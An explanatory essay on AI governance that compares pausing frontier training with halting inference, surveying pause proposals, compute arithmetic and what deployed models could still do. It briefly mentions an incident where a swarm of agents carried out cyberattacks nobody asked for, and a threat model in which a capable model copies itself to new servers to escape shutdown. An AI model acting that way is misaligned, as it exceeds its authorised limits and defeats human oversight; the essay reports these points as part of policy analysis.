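# Pausing Frontier AI Training Versus Halting Inference of Deployed Models

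## What is the difference between pausing training and halting inference?

A pause on artificial intelligence (AI) deliberately stops some part of the work of building or running AI models. Training is the computation that creates or changes a model, and inference is the computation that runs an existing model, for instance to answer a question. A training-only pause stops some or all new training but lets existing models keep running. An inference halt stops some or all existing models from running. Either can happen without the other. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported a two-week stop to part of its training. Two months earlier, a US government order had led Anthropic to switch off two finished models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

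### How developers make a model

These models are neural networks, which are layers of small calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Those strengths are the model's weights, also called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Instead of writing the weights by hand, the developer repeatedly feeds the network data, measures its mistakes, and has an algorithm adjust the weights slightly to reduce those mistakes.

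Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computing power. In this stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) by training on trillions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training then makes the model more useful. It includes fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as radiology images for a medical model. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt (called a rollout), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well.

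Training leaves the developer with a file containing the model's weights. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, even without the developer's consent. More than one copy usually exists, because developers train with many copies of the weights on different chips and save snapshots along the way.

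### What happens when a model runs

During inference, a model uses its weights to compute one token from the input text. The model adds that token to the input and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The weights do not change, no matter how many conversations the model is used for.

Developers update models after release by fine-tuning them further or connecting them to a database of recent facts. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is training, and a strict training-only pause would stop it. Database lookups could continue because they leave the weights unchanged.

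Running an agent is also inference, because the model's weights don't change, however long the task. An agent is a model plus software (called scaffolding) that gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory store or control of a computer. The model plans a step, the software carries it out and returns the result as new input, and the loop repeats.

A model can also perform better after its training ends. "Reasoning" models write out long intermediate working before they answer, and on hard problems the extra tokens help. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured this effect on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the others reached with about 111,000. (The post calls this gap 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts differ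 by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.) Scores also flattened beyond some number of tokens in every period the analysis covered. So under a ban on training, existing models could still improve by using more tokens, though apparently only up to a point.

### Counting the operations

As a rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP), and inference takes about 2N FLOP per token (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*).

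*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token in a forward pass. Inference consists of forward passes, so a model with N parameters uses 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a dataset of D tokens.

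Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Producing a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴, so running the model takes as many operations as training it only after thirty billion such answers. A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach that number in a month. The number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, so a model of any size reaches this point when it has processed three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on.

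The hardware differs even more than the totals suggest. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, they would need more than eleven years to train the invented model. Three H100s have enough memory to hold the trained model at two bytes per parameter. Barnett gives the same contrast for real systems, with 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs needed to train a frontier model and a single cluster of a few GPUs to run it. Anyone with more chips can run more copies, and Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* treats the work done as proportional to inference compute.

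Both formulas leave things out, and some of the omissions matter more now than they did in 2020:

- Kaplan and colleagues dropped the cost of attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. By their own formula, attention costs as much as everything else once the text in view is about twelve times as long, in tokens, as the network is wide. They worked with 1,024 tokens, so they could ignore it. For a network 10,000 units wide the point comes at 120,000 tokens, and an agent reading a large body of code can get there. Models differ here. Among four that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* covers, the delay before the first token grew with the square of the text's length for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, and close to linearly for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.
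- Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. N then means the active parameters, the convention that *NITP* (2026) follows. The open model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and activates 5.1 billion. Its operation count depends on the smaller number, but the chips still have to store the larger one.
- The 6 is itself a rounded figure. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a usual range of 5 to 8.
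- Operations are only part of what limits inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a new index that also compares chips on memory and on communication between them.
- The 6ND figure describes one successful run, without the failed runs and experiments that came before it.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it includes inference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each rollout, another for a reference model that scores how likely the same text was, and then the standard training computation. If both models are the same size, the total is 2N + 2N + 6N, or 10N operations per token. A fifth of these operations generate text, much as the same chips would do for a customer. A training pause would stop this generation because of its purpose, since nothing in the forward pass itself identifies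 it as training. Barnett, who relies on the distinction between training and inference more than most, adds that it reflects how developers build AI today and that later methods might blur it.

### Where a trained model can run

Inference is most visible in the provider's public service, which is an app or a programming interface. The model's weights stay on machines the provider owns or rents, customers send text and get text back, and the provider can shut down the service at will.

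The developer's own staff may also use the same model for coding, research or testing. This is called internal deployment, and it often starts before the public hears of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about systems that companies use only internally.

Some developers publish the weights. Such open-weight models run on the machines of whoever downloaded them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

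Finally, a model can run on machines that nobody authorised. A thief might copy the weights, or a sufficiently capable model might copy itself to new servers and obtain the computing power to keep running. Barnett discusses self-copying as a future possibility. The developer could not shut down a model that escaped in either way, even if a court ordered it to.

### How wide a halt can be

"Pause AI" can therefore mean anything from a small change in company plans to dark data centres. Arranged by roughly how much activity stops, the main options are:

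1. *New frontier pretraining.* Developers stop the largest runs that create new models. They can still post-train and run the models they have.
2. *All large training.* Big post-training runs stop as well. The MIRI draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise builds its "pause button" around a limit on the size of training runs. Companies could go on serving existing models, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says of the MIRI draft.
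3. *Internal use of the strongest models.* A developer's staff lose access to a model that the public may never have had. OpenAI did this to one of its own models, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts.
4. *Public use of named models.* Particular models go offline and the rest stay up, as in Anthropic's case.
5. *All large-scale inference.* Data centres stop serving AI models of any make, though small clusters and personal computers might carry on.
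6. *All AI chips.* Operators cut the power, which ends training, inference and anything else the chips were doing. Barnett treats this as a last resort for states that do not trust any method of monitoring what the chips compute.

A broader restriction can miss what a narrower one covers. A ban on all large training runs, for example, doesn't take any existing model offline. An order to shut down a named model does, but it still lets the developer train a successor. Cutting power to the chips stops both training and inference, but only on chips that can be found.

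### MIRI's three capacities

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists three capacities that an authority enforcing a halt may need: restricting training, which limits on training compute can do, restricting inference, and restricting post-training. The paper's reasons for restricting inference are to prevent misuse and to stop AI systems from carrying out AI research without adequate control. Only some of the tools for restricting training also restrict inference. For example, chips that can run models but cannot train them efficiently, an option the paper lists, would help enforce a training ban but would not stop anyone from running a dangerous model that already exists.

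Post-training has its own entry, although it is technically a kind of training, because the rules for it can differ, as they do in the MIRI draft treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and many had their weights online. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, but large modifications need enough chips for inspectors to notice. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model older than the treaty as post-training, which has a limit ten times lower. Without that clause, a developer could resume pretraining an existing model.

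The 2025 paper also remarks that if developers have already trained dangerous systems, governance has to focus on inference, and measures aimed at training lose relevance. This point is central to much of the later debate. Scher and colleagues take a slightly different position, that controls must then cover both inference and training. Their version seems better, because the existence of one dangerous model doesn't justify allowing a more dangerous successor.

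Controls on inference are also much harder to impose than controls on training, because inspectors would have to watch clusters of a few chips instead of data centers with tens of thousands. Deleting the model would not reassure rival states, because no one knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

The argument then depends on what counts as dangerous. Barnett's broad definition covers models that could directly cause catastrophic harm, models that could substantially help develop such a system, and models that someone could modify to do either. In August 2026, Barnett judged that existing systems did not meet this definition and so would let them keep running. A reader who thinks current models already greatly speed up AI research could accept each step of the argument and still conclude that a training-only pause comes too late.

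## What have pause proposals asked to stop?

Most of the well-known pause proposals would stop the training of new models and leave existing ones running. They differ on how large a training run must be to fall under the pause, how long the pause should last, and whether a finished model needs permission to be deployed. By late 2026 the dispute had also moved towards one kind of inference, the use of AI models to build better AI models. One prominent advocate of limiting that use opposes a pause.

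### The two calls of 2023

The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, who numbered 27,565 by early May 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and a government-imposed moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly.

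The signatories objected to a race towards ever-larger models that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. Other research would continue, and the signatories specifically asked for work on making existing systems more accurate, safe and interpretable. Much of that work involves fine-tuning, so they can't have wanted every kind of training to stop.

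Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explicitly excluded the use of systems already on the market from the pause. The call was aimed at the very few companies able to train models more powerful than GPT-4.

The threshold was less clear. The letter used the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" and the FAQ used "larger than GPT-4", but a smaller model with better training can be more powerful than a larger one. The Institute suggested total training compute as a measure but gave no number. It did not expect six months to be enough for the reforms it listed, such as new regulators and a system of audits, but hoped the competing companies would use the break to coordinate.

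Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in TIME that this was too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He expected the technology to kill everyone, whichever country built it, so he saw no reason to exempt anyone. He might have allowed one exception, for AI trained only to solve biology problems, without internet text, but he would have dropped it if it complicated the ban.

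Yudkowsky also wanted to shut down all the large GPU clusters, whereas the Institute wanted companies to stop an activity. Taken literally, his proposal would have stopped a lot of inference too. But he described the clusters as the places where developers refine the most powerful AIs, so the reason he gave was about training. He doesn't make clear whether he had inference in mind, or whether he would have let people run GPT-4 on the smaller machines that remained.

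### Separate rules for models in service

The campaign group PauseAI wants to require separate approvals for training and deploying AI models. Under the October 2024 version of its proposal, every member state of the United Nations would sign a treaty creating an AI safety agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (PauseAI, 2024). The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters. It would also have to approve deployments, after testers had tried to provoke dangerous behaviour from the model.

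For general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4, the treaty would forbid training unless someone can guarantee their safety. PauseAI counts a model as more powerful if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters,
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, or
- its developers can expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The pause would last until people know how to build the banned systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that this might never happen, in which case the ban would be permanent.

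PauseAI's proposal considers inference, but it sets no rule for models already in use when the agency is created. The approvals only decide whether a model may enter service. The proposal also suggests limiting the publication of "runtime improvements", because some "could drastically change what can be done with existing models". That limit would leave existing models running but make it harder to extend what they can do.

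The MIRI draft treaty of November 2025 has the most detailed rules of any proposal here. Besides the bans on large training and post-training runs, Scher and colleagues add a middle band for training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations. Before training a model in that band, a developer must report the code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The treaty's technical body could also exempt activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the upper limit.

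The previous section's hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model, trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would stay under both of PauseAI's numerical limits but use six times the compute MIRI's limit allows. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to regulate what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training. So they chose a number slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

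The low number also leaves a margin for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years under the treaty, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. So the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient to train. The ban covers research into better inference algorithms too, so companies could keep running their models but couldn't look for much better ways of running them.

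Existing services, such as current versions of ChatGPT, may continue. Owners keep their chips, but every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s must be kept in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor it.

However, if inspectors can't get enough assurance that a cluster is free of forbidden training, its operator must power it off. Scher and colleagues think that current technology for remote monitoring is too easy to bypass. They expect that, until it matures, chips would have to be either monitored continuously on site or shut down. The treaty could therefore stop quite a lot of inference despite being intended to protect it, at least in the early years and in places that inspectors are slow to reach.

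Scher and colleagues considered destroying or switching off the world's AI chips, which would stop inference as well as training. Breaking the agreement would then take a country much longer, since it would have to build up a chip industry first. But they think monitoring is feasible, so they weren't convinced that this benefit outweighed the drawbacks. Letting members keep using chips also gives countries a reason to join, and the coalition could add to that by cutting non-members off from AI services. Finally, as of August 2025, they didn't think existing models were obviously capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task).

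The agreement has no end date, and its authors think the halt might need to last decades. They suggest lifting it once there are strong controls on misuse and years of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters.

### Slowing AI research in 2026

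The MIRI draft's judgement about existing models has become outdated faster than the rest of the draft. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was describing his own company as well as its competitors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Both worries are partly about what models do when they run.

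His answer is to "pace" the frontier, which he says does not mean halting training. It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. The plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
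3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

In his follow-up essay of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) is more explicit about what he rejects, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. These seem to me more like reasons a pause is undesirable than reasons it is infeasible.

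Amodei's essay outlines legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. His proposals also cover inference. According to passages quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he wants governments to be able to block commercial releases, internal deployments and frontier training that pose an unacceptable risk. He also proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could run a significantly more capable new model but not use it to help improve future frontier models. Although Amodei opposes pausing, this is a restriction on inference that the signatories of 2023 never asked for.

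Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and thinks the waiting period is promising but too short. The group's model projects these median delays:

- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would put off the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.
- A 14-day period, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would put them off by about two and four weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress.
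- A six-week delay to one pretraining run, while other research continued, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland suspects that this figure is slightly too low.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the waiting period applies to each new model while the pretraining delay happens once. The figures also come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. Still, they illustrate why stopping only pretraining may achieve little if existing models keep doing research.

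Lifland thinks companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. Governments should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, either the AI Futures Project's Plan A or the MIRI draft, which Lifland calls Plan S. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about time. Lifland thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

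A pause on AI research would restrict some inference as well as training, because it would stop a developer's models from designing experiments or writing research code. Lifland's call for a pause doesn't address customers' use of the same models.

### Objections and replies

Soon after the 2023 letter appeared, Brookings, a research institution in Washington, objected in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* that a government moratorium would delay benefits in medicine, climate modelling, education and legal services. The Institute's exemption for existing systems answers part of this objection. A school could have kept using GPT-4 as a tutor during the pause, and would have missed only the better tutoring a later model might have offered. Brookings doesn't distinguish between losing existing systems and forgoing better ones. Scher and colleagues accept the second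 loss, listing forgone capabilities among the drawbacks of their plan, along with harm to industry and financial markets.

Brookings also doubted that anyone could enforce a moratorium, whether or not a US agency had the legal authority to order one. Data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many legitimate uses, so the government would depend on whistleblowers and on companies reporting themselves. It would also struggle to define which systems were too large, though the Institute had already suggested training compute as the measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives a fuller reply, proposing that governments track chips from the factory onwards and build limits into the hardware, though some of these mechanisms aren't ready to use. This reply seems right for the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make.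 Brookings has the better argument against banning small runs, which algorithmic progress keeps making more powerful.

A second round of objections came from people who mostly agreed that AI was dangerous. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

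Some participants preferred to save the pause until just before dangerous AI arrives, and others wanted it to last until a regulator was in place. David Manheim, who favoured a regulator, would have fast-tracked small models and trivial new applications of existing ones. So at least one participant considered existing models and chose to let them run. Manheim also reported meeting a "non-trivial group" who wanted to roll AI back to before GPT-4 for safety reasons. That presumably means withdrawing GPT-4 from use, which would be an inference halt.

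Chips keep improving during a pause on training, which creates an overhang. When the pause ends, companies can use several years of better hardware at once, and the sudden jump in capability gives them less chance to find mistakes in weaker systems first. This is a good objection to a short pause that doesn't restrict hardware. The MIRI draft treaty partly addresses this by banning research into more efficient AI chips and allowing limits on chip production, and PauseAI suggests considering hardware limits too. But chip stockpiles could still grow under the treaty, and faster chips would let existing models do more work during the pause.

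Brookings pointed out that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, and participants in the debate worried that the most careful companies would lose their lead. The Institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up. That reply applied only to a six-month pause, and by 2025 it was barely true even for that. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. They propose a treaty that covers everyone. When Gerald Monroe argued from the history of nuclear weapons that such treaties are impossible, Manheim replied that arms limits had slowed proliferation, and that bans on human cloning and on ozone-destroying chemicals had worked. Astral Codex Ten adds that governments could negotiate first and sign only if enough others did, so doubts about China are no reason to avoid talks.

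Nora Belrose objected to a pause by arguing that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that theoretical work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of that early work was right and even anticipated the direction of later research. A handful of researchers also said that GPT-4 gave them enough to work on. Amodei now takes a similar view to Belrose's about 2023, when he thinks there was little useful to do with extra time, but he calls current models an almost endless gold mine for research. If he is right, this objection to a training-only pause is much weaker than it was. It would apply more strongly to a full inference halt, because researchers have to run models to study them.

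Brookings expected a six-month moratorium to end in a quarrel over whether to extend it, leaving companies unable to plan. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of MIRI) worried instead that a temporary pause might become permanent, as some bans on genetic engineering have, and that it would then take increasingly harsh international pressure to maintain. Manheim doubted that a policy would survive once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, answered that she and PauseAI mostly wanted a long one, since alignment might take a long time or never succeed.

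Belrose thought a treaty strict enough to work would require some degree of global tyranny. Manheim answered that most treaties do some good and that none so far has led to tyranny. Scher and colleagues conceded that monitoring of chips and researchers could be abused, but argued that superintelligence in the hands of a few company leaders would be worse. Their argument is stronger the more likely superintelligence is without a treaty. Manheim concluded that in most of the debate, too, the two sides mostly disagreed about what would happen, and much less about what they valued.

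### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What stops | What may keep running | How long | Did the author consider inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Systems already on the market; most AI research | At least six months | Yes, and exempted it in the FAQ |
| Yudkowsky, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, 2023 | Large new training runs; all large GPU clusters | Unclear | Indefinitely | Unclear; his stated reason concerns training |
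| PauseAI, 2024 | Training of general systems beyond GPT-4, unless safe; deployment without approval | Narrow AI; no explicit rule for models already in service | Until safe and under democratic control, possibly forever | In part, through deployment approvals and limits on publishing runtime improvements |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations; post-training above 10²³; research towards superintelligence | Existing models, on chips that inspectors can monitor | No end date, possibly decades | Yes, and allowed it on conditions |
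| Amodei, 2026 | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors, for 60 to 90 days; whatever a government blocks as too risky | Training, at a slower pace | No fixed end; he hopes to gain a year or two | Yes, for releases, internal deployment and AI research |
| Lifland, 2026 | AI research and development | Not specified in the call for a pause | Until an international deal replaces it, or talks fail | Yes, for AI research; the call does not address customers' use |

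## What would continue under a pause limited to training?

A training-only pause stops developers from training new AI models, but existing models can still do everything they could do before. The pause deals with any danger from models that nobody has trained yet, while any danger from existing models remains and can get worse during the pause.

The risk from a deployed model can grow without further training because its weights are only one of the things that determine how much harm it can do. The number of copies also matters. One copy of a model that finds holes in software can do limited harm, but a million copies could search much of the world's important software at once. Risk also depends on autonomy, meaning how long a copy works before a person checks on it. A company may begin by approving every command an agent runs and end up skimming a weekly summary. A third factor is access.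 A model with permission to change a hospital's prescriptions is a greater risk than the same model when it can only read the appointment list.

The number of copies is likely to grow during a training pause. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Unless a pause also restricts chips, that growth continues, and with no new models to train, more of the capacity can go to running old ones. Computing also gets cheaper. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* assumes that GPU performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, which would multiply it by 16 in a decade. PauseAI is concerned with the training runs that would follow a pause, but the same factor applies to inference during one, so a budget that ran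 1,000 copies at the start would run 16,000 ten years later.

### Public services and internal models

Public chatbots and programming interfaces would stay online. Their providers could sign up more customers and connect the models to more of those customers' email, code and bank accounts. The safety tests done before release would then cover a narrower range of uses than the models actually had. But public services have the advantage that providers can monitor traffic and block accounts, and outsiders can test the models.

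Internal deployment is the harder case, because the strongest models may be ones the public has never used. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. That number is an off-the-cuff guess, but companies do seem to use more. A training-only pause would leave this gap in place. If it began after a company had finished a model but before release, the company could keep using the most capable model in existence internally for the whole pause.

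Outsiders might not know if a company made its best internal model much more capable. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of a model above the Act's compute threshold only once the developer places it on the EU market. Until then, no EU regulator would have to look at the model.

OpenAI's figures suggest how quickly internal use can grow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, the total running time of agents in its research organisation was below total human working time. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human one, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that by October the median was $2,400 and researchers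 at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Some of that rise came from new and more expensive models, which a training pause would have prevented. But researchers could still have increased their use by running more agents on existing models.

### What the freed chips could do

A pause also frees the chips that developers would have used for training. Suppose a developer was about to train a model with N parameters on D tokens and already has a finished model of the same size. The cancelled run would have taken 6ND operations. Running the finished model takes 2N operations per token, so the same computation could generate

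6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

The number of tokens the developer could generate with the cancelled run's compute does not depend on the model's size. If D, the number of training tokens, is 20 trillion, the total is 60 trillion. A single copy writing ten tokens a second would take about 190,000 years to produce that many. If the cancelled run would have lasted 100 days, its chips could instead keep roughly 700,000 copies writing for those 100 days. This is fairly close to an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which Ord cites, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it.

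The example simplifies a lot:

- It assumes that chips do as many useful operations per second in inference as in training. They usually do fewer, because generating text one token at a time leaves them waiting for data from memory.
- It counts only the tokens a model writes. Agents read far more than they write, and reading a token for the first time also takes about 2N operations. An agent that reads nine new tokens for each one it writes gets a tenth of the output, or 19,000 years' worth.
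- It leaves out attention, which gets expensive when the text is long.
- The finished model might be smaller than the planned one. With a third of the active parameters, it would generate three times as many tokens.
- It covers one successful run. A pause that also stopped failed runs and experiments would free more chips.
- A year of tokens isn't a year of work. Much of the text is intermediate reasoning, and some of it is wrong.

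So the figure could easily be out by a factor of ten. Even then, one cancelled run pays for a great deal of running.

One small piece of evidence that a company would move chips to other work comes from August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its strongest class of model, to more secure research environments. In the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra fell by 59.2% in the following week. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra had about a quarter of the total beforehand. OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls will naturally flow to other uses in the research organisation.

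This evidence covers one company over one week, and the chips were used to train other models, which a general training pause would forbid. It supports only the claim that expensive chips don't stay idle for long. If all training were paused, inference would be the obvious remaining use for them. The chips wouldn't all have to be in one huge data centre, because inference is easier than training to spread across sites.

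### Getting more from fixed weights

A model could become more capable under a strict pause, apart from any increase in the number of copies running. The pause fixes the weights, but what a model can do also depends on how people run it.

The simplest change is to let a deployed model reason for longer. On the evidence Ord reviews, ten times more inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining compute. Ruiloba Portilla later found that on science questions, about 14 times more tokens made up for a tenfold gap in training compute, which is towards the top of that range.

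These factors multiply, so four tenfold increases in inference would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times more pretraining, if the relationship held that far. Ord gives an example near the middle of that range, in which a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The MIRI draft treaty's limit is also 10²⁴, so a model trained at that limit might, on some tasks, match one trained with a thousand times more compute.

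Ord says the gains from extra inference compute tend to level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past this plateau takes substantial research and engineering. Some of that work is training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to get its first reasoning model, o1, to make good use of extra tokens, and a strict pause would stop anyone from doing the same for a model that hasn't had this training. But Ord also notes that companies keep increasing the amount of compute a model can use before the gains level off. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

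Longer reasoning also uses chips that could otherwise run more copies. If each copy uses a hundred times more inference, the 700,000 copies in the freed-compute example become 7,000. People who warn about both "millions of copies" and "much smarter through more thinking" are sometimes counting the same chips twice. However, an owner can use short reasoning for routine tasks and very long reasoning for the few problems that matter most. This is a safety concern because someone who wants to design one weapon needs only one good answer.

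A second method is to make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would then have a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer, so the method works best where answers are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics.

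AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows how much search can add to fixed weights. Its final network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, about the level of a professional. With a search through thousands of possible continuations, the same network had a rating of 5,185, at a time when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Under the standard rating formula, the version without search would beat the version with it in about one game in 200,000. Go suits search unusually well because its rules are exact and every game has a clear winner, which isn't true of most jobs.

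Deployed models could continue to work on mathematical proofs during a pause limited to training. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recounts how an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Much of that success came from new training, but the system spent those 88 hours on inference, so a training pause that began the week before would not have stopped it.

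Better tools and instructions can also improve a deployed model without further training. For example, a model with a compiler and a set of tests can find mistakes in the programs it writes, instead of guessing whether the programs work. These improvements are ordinary software and text, so they spread easily. PauseAI wants to restrict such runtime improvements but concedes that this would be harder to enforce than limits on compute, because hardware is easier to trace than software.

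Agents can also work in teams. One agent divides a job, passes the parts to others and has another check the results. A growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once, counting the helpers that their agents start. How much a team helps depends on how much of the job can be divided, because adding agents doesn't speed up a series of steps that each depend on the last.

All these methods build on what the model learned in training, and it isn't clear how much they can add. There is little public evidence on how much a single frozen model improves as its tools get better. Most measured gains from 2025 and 2026 come from comparing a new model with an old one, so they mix the effects of new weights with the effects of better ways to run them.

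### Models that do AI research

AI research is the use of running models that bears most directly on a pause. It produces algorithms, code and data, all of which remain useful later. A company could collect them throughout a training pause and use them together on the day it ended.

OpenAI's November 2026 figures suggest that its agents already do a good share of the routine work. In October they completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone.

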